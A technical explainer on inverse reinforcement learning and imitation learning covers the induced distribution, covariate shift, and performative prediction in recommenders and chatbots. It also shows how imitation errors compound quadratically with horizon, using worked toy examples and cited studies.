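# Inverse reinforcement learning and distribution shift in interactive learning systems

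## Policies, demonstrations and the data a learner creates

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that use recorded behaviour to infer a reward function, a numerical score that would explain that behaviour. Researchers often use the inferred reward to train a system to behave the same way, such as a car that drives like a careful human. IRL is part of imitation learning, the broader problem of getting a machine to perform a task by copying someone who does it well.

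Many systems that learn by imitation are interactive learning systems, meaning that their outputs affect the inputs they receive later. A car that drifts towards the kerb gets camera images of the kerb. A recommender that shows a user only cooking videos collects reactions only to cooking videos. The situations such a system creates in use may therefore differ from those in its training data. Such a mismatch is called a distribution shift.

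Supervised learning, the standard way to train a predictor, leaves this loop out. The training set consists of pairs (x, y), such as photographs with labels for whether each contains a cat. An algorithm searches a class of functions for the one with the lowest average loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the labels. Low loss on old photographs is only useful if it carries over to new ones, and the usual argument that it does assumes that training and test examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning they are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Under that assumption, with enough examples and a simple enough class of functions, low training loss implies low loss on new examples with high probability. Swamy (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Efficient Interactive Learning*, bases the argument on the test distribution being the same as the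 training distribution. A cat classifier's mistakes don't change the next photograph. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) pointed out that researchers usually treated imitation as supervised learning even though the learned policy influences its own test inputs.

### Decisions in sequence

The usual model of a system that acts is the Markov decision process. At each step t, the environment is in a state $s_t$ and the system takes an action $a_t$. A transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function $r(s, a)$ scores the action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still affects what happens next. The number of decisions in an episode, T, is called the horizon.

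A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. One run of a policy in its environment is a rollout, a sequence $s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T, a_T$. Rollouts of the same policy can differ, since the policy, the environment or both may involve chance, so the measure of a policy is its expected total reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

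The value function $V^\pi_t(s)$ is the expected total reward from step t onward when starting in state s and following π. The Q-function $Q^\pi_t(s, a)$ is the expected total reward when the first action is a and π is followed afterwards. Subtracting V from Q gives the expected gain or loss from taking a at step t instead of following π, then returning to π.

How much a loss of 50 points matters depends on the scale of the rewards, so that scale also needs a symbol. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) let the total reward of an episode lie between 0 and R. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, R is at most T.

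### A recommender, a chatbot and a car

*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a Pinterest recommender whose state is a numerical summary of the user's interests plus a list of the last L items shown, each paired with the user's reaction, such as save, hide or exit. The action is the next item, chosen from hundreds of millions. The reward is a weighted sum over the possible reactions, and an episode is one session, which ends when the user leaves. The transition adds the new item and reaction to the list and drops the oldest pair. The items, which make up half of the list, are the recommender's own earlier output. The designers also choose how much history the state includes. A larger L keeps more, but the number of possible states grows exponentially with L.

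For a chatbot, the action can be a token (a word or fragment of a word) or a whole reply. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat each token as an action. The state is the text so far, and the transition adds the new token to the end. From "The color of the sky", the action "is" always leads to "The color of the sky is", and the action "blue" then finishes the sentence, so this episode has T = 2. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *ATPO*, train a model to ask patients clarifying questions before it answers. They add a second level above the tokens, where the action is a complete reply, the state is the conversation up to the user's latest message, and the user's answer completes the transition.

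The two descriptions differ in their transitions and their horizons. *SeeUPO* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, notes that token-level transitions are deterministic within a single reply but not across several turns, because the model doesn't control what the user types next. A conversation with eight replies of fifty tokens each has T = 8 if each reply is a step and T = 400 if each token is a step, which matters for any result about how errors grow with T.

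Sun and van der Schaar also stress that the chatbot's model lacks a predefined reward. The states, actions and transitions are easy to write down, but the designer has no formula for a helpful answer, so the reward has to come from data.

For the self-driving car in *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), the state covers the map with its lanes and traffic lights, the positions, speeds and headings of other road users, fixed obstacles, and the car's own motion. The action is two numbers between −1 and 1, one for steering and one for acceleration. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a car in the CARLA driving simulator to make 20 decisions a second, so one minute of driving has a horizon of T = 1200. The inputs to Kieto's policy cover only the last quarter of a second of camera, laser-scanner, speed and route data. Strictly, these are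 observations, which may leave out part of the state, but much of the theory ignores the distinction.

### The induced distribution

Once the environment and the starting point are fixed, the policy alone determines how often each state comes up. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write $d^t_\pi$ for the distribution of the state at step t when π has chosen all the earlier actions, and average it over the episode:

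$$d_\pi = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d^t_\pi$$

This average is the induced distribution of π. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026) describes how to sample from it by running the policy once, picking one of the T steps with equal probability, and recording the state at that step.

A toy road illustrates this. It has three states side by side: the lane, the shoulder and the grass. Steering left moves the car one place towards the lane, or keeps it in the lane if it is already there. Steering right moves it one place towards the grass, or keeps it on the grass if it is already there. The car starts in the lane, T is 4, and every step that begins in the lane earns a reward of 1.

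Policy A always steers left, so it never leaves the lane. Policy B steers left in the lane nine times out of ten and right the tenth time; anywhere else it tosses a fair coin. At step 2, B is in the lane with probability 0.9 and on the shoulder with probability 0.1. To be in the lane at step 3, it must either have stayed there (0.9 × 0.9) or have come back from the shoulder (0.1 × 0.5), which adds up to 0.86. Carrying on in the same way gives:

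| | Lane | Shoulder | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, step 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, step 2 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0 |
| B, step 3 | 0.860 | 0.090 | 0.050 |
| B, step 4 | 0.819 | 0.111 | 0.070 |
| Induced distribution of B | 0.895 | 0.075 | 0.030 |
| Induced distribution of A | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Policies A and B have the same road, starting point and rewards, but about one in ten of B's inputs is a state that never occurs under A.

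From the table, the expected total reward J(A) is 4, and J(B) is 1 + 0.9 + 0.86 + 0.819 = 3.579. If the car steers right at the first step and then follows A, it collects 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 3 instead of 4, so the Q-function of A for that first action is 3. More generally, J(π) equals T times the average reward under $d_\pi$, so a policy affects its total reward both through what it does in each state and through which states it reaches.

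Nobody can fill in such a table for a real road, because the transition rule is unknown and far too complicated. As Ross and colleagues note, the only way to learn about $d_\pi$ is to run $\pi$ and collect samples.

### Learning from an expert

An expert, written π\*, is the policy that a learner imitates. It can be a person, a group of people or another program. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes experts as proficient and adds that the learner is generally not meant to outperform them. A proficient expert need not be optimal, and Foster and colleagues allow the expert to be any policy. A demonstration is a recorded rollout of the expert, normally with states and actions but no rewards, and n is the number of demonstrations. Some datasets hold less, and Canevaro and colleagues work from states alone.

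Behaviour cloning is supervised learning on these recordings, with the states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, lays it out as a short procedure. The designer collects demonstrations, chooses a model for the policy and chooses a loss that measures disagreement with the expert; an optimiser then adjusts the model until the loss is low. In its simplest form the loss is the share of recorded steps at which the policy and the expert differ:

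$$\hat{L}(\pi) = \frac{1}{nT}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[\pi(s^i_t) \neq a^i_t\right]$$

Here i indexes the demonstrations, and the bracket equals 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise. Language models usually minimise a different loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the recorded token. We write ε for the average per-step error on fresh states drawn from the expert's induced distribution.

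Kieto's car shows the procedure at a modest scale. The data are 448 recordings of the simulator's autopilot, about 3.3 hours of driving, and 89% of it is straight ahead. On moments of those recordings held back from training, the policy's steering was off by about 0.013 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. Kieto declines to treat that figure as evidence that the car can drive, because it measures error on the expert's states only. (In Kieto's runs the car did go on to drive for hours on an otherwise empty road without a collision, though Kieto reports this as something observed, with no systematic measurement behind it.)

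The toy road shows why the caution is justified. Let A be the expert and B a learner, and add a second learner, C, which also steers right one time in ten in the lane but always steers back once it has left the lane. A's demonstrations contain only lane states, so B and C both have ε = 0.1, and no number of further demonstrations from A would distinguish them. Yet J(C) is 3.719, while J(B) is 3.579. The correct action on the shoulder is to steer left both during training and in use, and only the frequency of shoulder states changes. This is covariate shift, a distribution shift in which the inputs change but the correct answer to each input does not.

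The imitation gap is the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi})$$

where $\hat{\pi}$ is the learned policy. It is 0.421 for B and 0.281 for C, and on some tasks it grows faster than in proportion to T. It can be negative, since an expert that is not optimal leaves room for a learner to do better by luck or otherwise. The learner cannot calculate the gap from demonstrations, because they contain no rewards. Theorists get around this by bounding the gap for every reward function in some broad class, so that the true one is covered whichever it is.

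Offline imitation methods, such as behaviour cloning, learn only from recorded demonstrations, while online methods also learn from the learner's own rollouts. Swamy sorts the methods by what they require. Behaviour cloning needs neither an environment to practise in nor an expert to query, IRL in its usual form needs the environment, and methods that ask the expert for the right action in states the learner has reached need both. Foster and colleagues use "online" only for methods that query the expert.

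Canevaro and colleagues trained a small network by behaviour cloning, then trained the same architecture on its own rollouts in a simulator, with a reward for staying close to the recorded human's path and speed. On a test from the nuPlan driving benchmark in which other cars react to the learner, the cloned version scored 32.36 and the version trained on rollouts scored 86.51. This comparison probably overstates the case against offline training, because more elaborate planners that learned from recorded driving, often with extra training objectives or altered copies of the data, scored between 77 and 83 on the same test.

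The policies an imitator can represent also limit how well it can do. A problem is realizable if the learner's policy class, the set of policies that training can choose from, contains the expert's policy, and misspecified if it does not. On the toy road, the problem is realizable if the class includes "always steer left". If every policy in the class steers right at least one time in ten, the problem is misspecified, and ε stays at 0.1 or above however large n becomes. Foster and colleagues mostly assume realizability, which is a strong assumption when the expert has information that the learner lacks. Kieto's autopilot acts on the simulator's internal data, and at a junction the route in the learner's input can point down a different road from the one the autopilot is about to take. A policy restricted to the learner's inputs probably could not match the autopilot at every such turn.

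Reinforcement learning finds a policy with a high expected total reward, given an environment and a reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that explains an expert's demonstrations in a given environment, and often also returns a policy that does well on that reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), posed the inverse problem for optimal behaviour, a condition that most human drivers, for example, probably do not meet.

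## Why recommenders and chatbots are not ordinary prediction problems

Like the car on the toy road, recommenders and chatbots change their own data at each step. They also change it in two slower ways that the toy road leaves out. A recommender collects reactions only to the items it shows, so it has no data on how people would react to the others. People's behavior also changes after weeks of using a system, and the system's next version trains on that changed behavior.

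### Three kinds of self-caused shift

Within an episode, each output becomes part of the next input. If a chatbot gets a date wrong in its first sentence, it writes its second with that error in its input. This change in inputs is covariate shift as long as the state contains everything relevant.

Missing labels are a different problem. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives the example of a bank that lends only to applicants its model rates as safe, and so never finds out whether the others would have repaid. Whether this counts as covariate shift depends on how the bank chose. It does if the bank used only the features in its database, because applicants with the same features would then repay at the same rate whether or not they were approved. The records just contain too few applicants of some types. But if loan officers also relied on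 unrecorded impressions from interviews, approved applicants are probably safer than rejected applicants with identical features, and a model trained on the approved ones learns the wrong repayment rate for the rest.

The slowest change happens across deployments, when people respond to a model and the next model trains on the resulting data. This change can be covariate shift or concept shift. Fybish and Susnjak describe a hospital triage system that alters which patients turn up while the link between symptoms and illness stays the same, which is covariate shift. They also describe a model that predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital. Staff give the high-risk patients extra care, and if the care works, patients with those features stop coming back. The correct prediction for the same input has then changed, which is concept shift.

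Data also drift for reasons unrelated to the model. An ageing population changes a hospital's patients whatever model the hospital uses. Falling accuracy can look the same whether or not the model caused the drift, so the test is whether the data would have changed in the same way under a different model. The best way to find out is to run two models at the same time on randomly chosen groups of people. A holiday or an epidemic affects both groups, so a difference between them comes from the models.

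Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, worked out how much harm a self-caused concept shift does in a simple case. Let the outcome for a person with features x be g(x) + αŷ plus noise, where ŷ is the deployed model's prediction about that person and α is the strength of its influence. An analyst fits a predictor to data collected under an old model f, and the bank then switches to a new model f′. With squared error as the loss, the analyst's predictor gets worse by

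$$\alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x) - f'(x))^2\right]$$

If α is 0.5 and the two models differ by 0.2 for every applicant, the extra loss is 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. The extra loss disappears only if predictions have no influence or the two models agree. More data from the old model doesn't reduce it. Recording the predictions might help, because an analyst could then estimate α. But if every applicant with the same features received the same prediction, the effect of the features generally can't be separated from the effect of the prediction. Adding a little randomness to the predictions makes it possible to separate the two effects.

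### Exposure bias in recommender logs

In recommenders, the missing-label problem takes the form of exposure bias. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes how this bias can sustain itself. If a recommender underestimates a user's interest in some type of video, it rarely shows that type, the user produces few reactions to it, and the estimate stays too low. Luo and colleagues add that many platforms may change their policy only when new evidence is strong enough to justify the cost. The few reactions may never provide enough evidence, so the error can last indefinitely. The same lack of reactions makes it hard for anyone to infer what users want from the recommender's logs.

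Exposure bias also distorts evaluation. The usual offline test hides part of the log and measures how well a new recommender predicts it. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, point out that this test favours recommenders similar to the one that produced the log. Their example is MovieLens, a film-recommendation site whose public datasets are a common benchmark. The site recommends films by collaborative filtering, which looks for patterns in what similar users liked, so other collaborative-filtering methods will probably do well on its data just because they work in a similar way.

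One remedy is to reweight the log. Suppose an old system chose videos at random, showing a cooking video 90% of the time and a chess video 10% of the time, and we want to estimate how users would react to a system that shows each half the time. Each chess reaction gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each cooking reaction gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The estimate is right on average but noisy, because a few chess reactions have large weights. The method doesn't work if the old system never showed chess, because the log then has no chess reactions to reweight. It also requires the platform to have recorded the probability of showing each video.

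The other remedy is to show some things at random. Netflix did this in an experiment reported in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025). It randomly assigned users to eight groups of about a million each and gave each group a category, such as unscripted shows or films. For five weeks, it replaced a random subset of the other titles in each group's recommendations with titles from that category. The resulting changes in viewing were therefore due to the recommendations and not to whatever had led the algorithm to choose those titles.

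Even a randomised trial can mislead if the systems share data, because random assignment makes the groups of users comparable but doesn't separate the systems' learning processes. Platforms usually test a new recommender on a small share of users in an A/B test. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) explains that such a test can misjudge a full launch because the old recommender still largely shapes the environment in which the new one runs. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) discusses a related bias that appears when two recommenders in a test train on each other's data, and cites a field experiment that found this bias in a production system.

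### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard mathematical account of change across deployments. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for the parameters of a model. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution of supervised learning with a distribution map, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which gives the distribution of features and outcomes that results from deploying the model θ. It plays the same role here as the induced distribution $d_\pi$ does for a policy. If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss of the model on a data point z, the performative risk is the expected loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

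$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

This is hard to minimise because θ appears twice, and the designer usually doesn't know the distribution map. What companies do in practice is retrain. They deploy a model, collect data, fit a new model to the data and deploy that:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_k)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

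A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. The two can differ, which Perdomo and colleagues illustrate with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The same arithmetic applies to clicks. Suppose half the users are fans of a topic and half are not, and a recommender predicts that fans will click on a video with probability 1/2 + θ and the others with probability 1/2 − θ. Without the recommender's influence, fans click 70% of the time and the others 30%. But the recommender displays the video more prominently to users with a higher predicted click probability, which raises the true probability for fans to 0.7 + 0.2θ and lowers it for the others by the same amount.

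A model trained on the original data has θ = 0.2 and predicts that 70% of fans will click. Once it is running, 74% do. Retraining raises θ to 0.24, and with further retraining it settles at 0.25, where the model's prediction for fans matches their 75% click rate. That model is stable, with an expected squared error of 0.1875. The optimal model has θ = 1/3 and a lower error of about 0.183. Its probabilities are less accurate, since it predicts 83% for fans and only 77% click, but it pushes the two groups' click rates further apart, which makes individual clicks easier to predict.

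A model can achieve a low loss by fitting people as they are or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a later survey of the field, call these learning and steering. Because steering also lowers the loss, a low performative risk is not evidence that a recommender serves its users. The survey also compares stable models to echo chambers, since the data that a stable model generates never contradict it. A designer can check for stability with current data alone, but checking for optimality requires knowing what would happen under models that nobody has deployed.

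Retraining does not always settle down. Whether it does depends mainly on the sensitivity of the distribution map, which we write κ. It is the smallest number for which

$$W_1\left(\mathcal{D}(\theta), \mathcal{D}(\theta')\right) \le \kappa\,\|\theta - \theta'\|$$

holds for every pair of models. $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one has to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other. Two properties of the loss matter as well. Its curvature in θ must be at least some γ > 0, and its gradient must change by at most β times any change in the data or in θ. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable model if

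$$\kappa < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The proof compares two deployed models a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most κd, so the gradients of the two retraining problems differ by at most βκd. Because the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ, the two minima are at most βκd/γ apart. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance by at most κβ/γ, and if that factor is below 1, retraining converges to the same model from any starting point. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that for each of the three assumptions, there are problems that violate it on which retraining never converges. A convex loss with flat stretches can still lead to the best model in ordinary supervised learning, but it may not when the deployed model affects the data.

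Their counterexample for high sensitivity has a single parameter. To give it a setting, suppose a platform predicts that a new video will get θ thousand views and promotes it accordingly. Without promotion it would get 1 thousand, and each predicted thousand adds κ thousand, so the outcome is 1 + κθ. With squared error, γ equals β, and retraining sets the new prediction to the last outcome. Starting from a prediction of 0:

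| Round of retraining | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 1.938 |
| κ = 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| κ = 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.75 | 8.125 | 13.188 |

At κ = 0.5 the predictions approach 2, which is stable because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. At κ = 1 no stable prediction exists. At κ = 1.5 there is one at −2, meaningless as a number of views, and retraining moves away from it. (No real video gets unlimited views, so at some point the response would have to flatten out.)

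When outcomes jump in response to small changes in a prediction, there may be no stable prediction. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, discuss a navigation system that sends so many drivers down the fastest route that the route is no longer fast. In an extreme version, every driver takes a road if its predicted congestion, on a scale from 0 to 1, is below one half, and no driver takes it otherwise. Predicting 0 then produces congestion of 1 and predicting 1 produces congestion of 0, so retraining alternates between the two forever. If the outcome instead responds continuously to the prediction, and both lie between 0 and 1, at least one prediction will come true after it is published. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount this argument, which the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and, separately, Herbert Simon made in 1954.

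The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before it. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe performative prediction as a special case of a Markov decision process in which the action is the choice of model and the environment has no memory. Performative prediction is therefore closer to a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the reward of the one it chose. Real users remember, and a platform probably cannot undo the effects of a bad recommender by switching back to the old one.

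### Simulated loops and measured ones

Much of the research on recommender feedback loops relies on simulations, since few researchers can experiment on a large platform. The results depend heavily on how the simulated users are modeled.

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users with fixed tastes, which isolates the effect of retraining a recommender on its own log. They tested six recommenders, including a random one and an ideal one that knew each user's true preferences, and averaged the results over ten runs. For each user, they found the most similar other user and measured the overlap between the items the two had consumed. When a recommender trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the level under ideal recommendations and then fell back. When it retrained at every step, the overlap kept rising above the ideal level, with no corresponding gain in how much users valued what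 they consumed. Users who got less value from the recommendations generally had more of this excess overlap. In a preliminary test, reweighting the data reduced the overlap and increased the value users got.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, assumed instead that tastes change. In their simulation, a recommender shows one user five items at a time. A click moves the user's interest in an item by a small fixed amount, and the absence of a click moves it by the same amount the other way. Over 5,000 steps, averaged over 30 runs, interests drifted furthest and fastest under a recommender that always picked the fastest-drifting items, followed by one that knew the user's current interests exactly. Drift was slower under two bandit algorithms that explore, and slowest under random recommendations. Greater accuracy therefore made the drift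 worse. However, Jiang and colleagues had also proved that interests obeying this kind of rule go to extremes under any recommender that keeps showing the same items, so the drift itself followed from the assumed rule. The simulation is evidence about which recommenders speed up the drift, but not about whether real interests behave this way. As one remedy, they suggest steadily enlarging the pool of items so that no item has to come up too often.

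A newer simulation, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), started from the purchase histories of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 Last.fm users. It then simulated what these people would do next under several recommenders that retrained periodically. At each choice, a user followed the recommender with a fixed probability and otherwise chose alone. At the end of the simulation, users who followed recommendations more often sometimes had more varied consumption. But at any given probability, each individual's variety fell over time with every recommender and on both datasets.

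It isn't clear how much of the fall in variety the recommenders caused. Barlacchi and colleagues report that the probability of following recommendations mainly affected the level of variety, not its long-term course. When the simulated users chose without recommendations, 80% of the items they considered were generally popular or already familiar to them, and that rule could narrow their choices by itself.

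The most direct measurement in real users comes from a randomised experiment that Luo and colleagues ran on a large short-video platform. The platform wanted people to sleep more, so between 1 and 5 a.m. it boosted short videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. During the campaign week, users who received the boost used the platform 14.75% more late at night and 2.18% more overall than a control group. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

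According to Luo and colleagues, the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos. The campaign forced it to show more, the users responded, and the recommender learned from their responses and kept recommending similar content. The randomisation establishes that the campaign caused the increase, but it is weaker evidence for this explanation, since some viewers may have acquired a new taste for celebrities or a habit of staying up. The platform's logs show more related content in the feeds after the campaign, which supports the idea that the recommender changed. To properly separate changes in the recommender from changes in the users, the platform would have had to freeze the recommender for some of the treated users.

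There is also good evidence that people themselves change. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations towards more conservative views on policy and current events, which is a small effect. Of those who switched, 11.7% followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. Party identification did not change significantly. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had already been using it.

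Gauthier and colleagues think part of the reason is that people keep following the accounts they found through the algorithm. If so, a chronological feed shows different posts to someone who has used the algorithm before than to someone who hasn't, a kind of memory that the basic theory of performative prediction leaves out. The two groups had chosen their original feeds themselves, so other differences between them could also explain the asymmetry. The experiment also didn't track retraining, so it covers only the users' side of the feedback loop.

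### Regret, and whether the difference is one of kind

Interactive systems differ from ordinary predictors in degree. A model has no feedback loop if nobody acts on its predictions, but the same model acquires one as soon as a bank uses it to set interest rates. In the theory of performative prediction, κ measures how strongly the data respond to the deployed model, and ordinary supervised learning is the case κ = 0. Larger values form a continuous range, and when κ is small, the stable model and the optimal one are close together under mild conditions on the loss.

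There is also a theory of learning that covers both cases. Online learning makes no assumption about where the data come from. In each round k, the learner picks an option $f_k$, then sees a loss function $\ell_k$ and suffers the loss $\ell_k(f_k)$. An opponent may choose the loss functions, so no guarantee about the total loss is possible. The usual measure is instead regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best single option in hindsight:

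$$\mathrm{Reg}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell_k(f_k) - \min_f \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell_k(f)$$

An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret, Reg(K)/K, goes to zero as the number of rounds K grows, whatever the losses. Swamy gives an example with three options and two loss functions:

| | Loss in odd rounds | Loss in even rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Option 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Option 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

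A learner starts with option 1 and then always picks the option that did best in the previous round. It alternates between options 1 and 2, is wrong every time, and has a total loss of 100 after 100 rounds. Always picking option 3 would have given a total loss of 1, so the regret is 99, or 0.99 per round.

Multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret algorithm, does much better. It starts each option with a weight of 1 and picks options at random in proportion to their weights. After each round it shrinks each option's weight according to that option's loss, for instance multiplying it by $e^{-0.2}$ for a loss of 1. After 100 rounds the weights of options 1 and 2 are about 0.00005 and that of option 3 is 0.82. The expected total loss is about 7, most of it from the early rounds. With a suitable shrinking factor, the average regret goes to zero over longer runs. Gradient descent, the usual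 way of training neural networks, is also no-regret when the losses are convex, but the losses of neural networks generally are not.

In prediction, the options are predictors and $\ell_k(f)$ is the loss of f on the k-th example. If the examples are i.i.d., a no-regret learner eventually predicts as well on average as the best predictor in its class, which is the aim of supervised learning. The regret guarantee still holds if the distribution shifts, even when the learner's own behaviour causes the shift. Swamy therefore treats online learning as a generalisation of statistical learning and as the more natural framework for sequential problems.

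This largely answers the claim that the problems differ in kind, but two gaps remain. In the setting just described, the learner sees the whole loss function after each round, including the loss for options it didn't choose, while a recommender sees only the reaction to what it showed. No-regret algorithms exist for that case too, but they have to explore, which means sometimes showing people things they probably won't like.

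The other gap is in the definition of regret, which compares the learner with other options on the data that arrived, even though a different option might have produced different data. In the click example, a recommender that stays at the stable value of 0.25 has an average regret that goes to zero, because no other fixed value would have done better in the long run on the clicks it collected. But a recommender that used 1/3 from the start would have produced different clicks and had a lower loss on them.

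## How small imitation errors grow with the length of the task

In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau, at Carnegie Mellon University, built ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer a vehicle by imitating a human driver. *Introduction to Imitation Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Barnes, describes a three-layer network that took a 30-by-32-pixel image as input and had about five minutes of training data for each type of road. A person who drives well for five minutes stays near the middle of the lane, so the recording contains hardly any examples of steering back from the edge. Pomerleau warned that the network would perform poorly if its training examples didn't cover the conditions it was likely to meet. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) credits him as the first in imitation learning to observe covariate shift caused by a policy's own actions.

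Two decades later, Ross and Bagnell showed that this shift can make the imitation gap of a cloned policy grow with the square of the horizon.

### The quadratic bound

Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's at step $t$, in a state drawn from the expert's rollouts. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over the episode.

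Now run the learner and the expert side by side from the same start and with the same luck. Until they first disagree, they pass through the same states and earn the same rewards, so the first disagreement comes at step t with probability at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that the learner may be in a state that the expert never visits, and ε contains no information about what it does there. In the worst case it earns nothing from step t to the end, while the expert earns 1 at each of those T − t + 1 steps. Adding up the possibilities gives

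$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T - t + 1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; \varepsilon T^2$$

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that a first mistake can spoil. If the total reward lies between 0 and R, a first mistake can reduce it by at most R, and the same argument gives a bound of εTR. In an ordinary prediction problem with T separate examples, each error would add one point to the loss, and the expected loss would be εT.

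The learner can't lose more than T, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/T. Kieto's simulated car makes 1,200 decisions a minute, so at an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is uninformative for even one minute of driving.

### A cliff and a loop

Some problems reach the bound. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses one called CLIFF. At each step, a walker can stay on a path or step over the edge. The expert never steps over. A walker who does stays at the bottom until the episode ends, and loses one point for the step over the edge and one for every step spent at the bottom.

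Let T be 100 and ε be 0.001. If each error lost the learner one point, the expected loss would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. But a learner that steps over the edge 10% of the time at the first step and makes no errors at the other 99 has the same ε. It has a 10% chance of losing all 100 points, so its expected loss is 10. A test on held-out demonstrations would still show one error per thousand steps.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, explain the quadratic growth with a more even case, in which the learner has the same chance of a mistake at every step and never recovers. Its first error comes at step t with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and costs T − t + 1. With ε = 0.001, the expected losses are:

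| Horizon T | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each error costs one point | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Even error rate, no recovery | 1.25 | 4.9 | 18.8 |
| All error at the first step, no recovery | 2.5 | 10 | 40 |

Doubling the horizon doubles the loss in the top row and roughly quadruples it in the other two.

In the loop example, which goes back to Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's 2011 paper, a learner can recover from a mistake. *Imitation Learning as Game-Solving*, lecture notes by Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), gives a version in which the expert moves from the start into a state that earns 1 per step and stays there. Two learners do the same, except that at every step each slips out with probability ε into a state that earns nothing. One returns immediately and loses about 0.1 over 100 steps with ε = 0.001. The other never returns and loses about 4.7. As with learners B and C on the toy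 road, no offline algorithm can tell the two apart from the demonstrations.

Recoverability, written μ, is the most total reward that a policy can lose through a single wrong action if the expert acts from then on. It is 1 in the loop, because the expert would go straight back, and T on the cliff, where even the expert is stuck. A low μ alone doesn't protect a cloned policy, because the learner keeps acting after a mistake, as the second learner in the loop shows. Ross and colleagues proved that a policy with error rate ε on its own states, rather than the expert's, loses at most μεT, which is why an expert is asked to label the states the learner reaches. On the cliff this bound is εT² again. Swamy and colleagues show that in some problems of that type, the learner's error rate has to fall in proportion to 1/T to avoid quadratic growth, even if the learner can question the expert.

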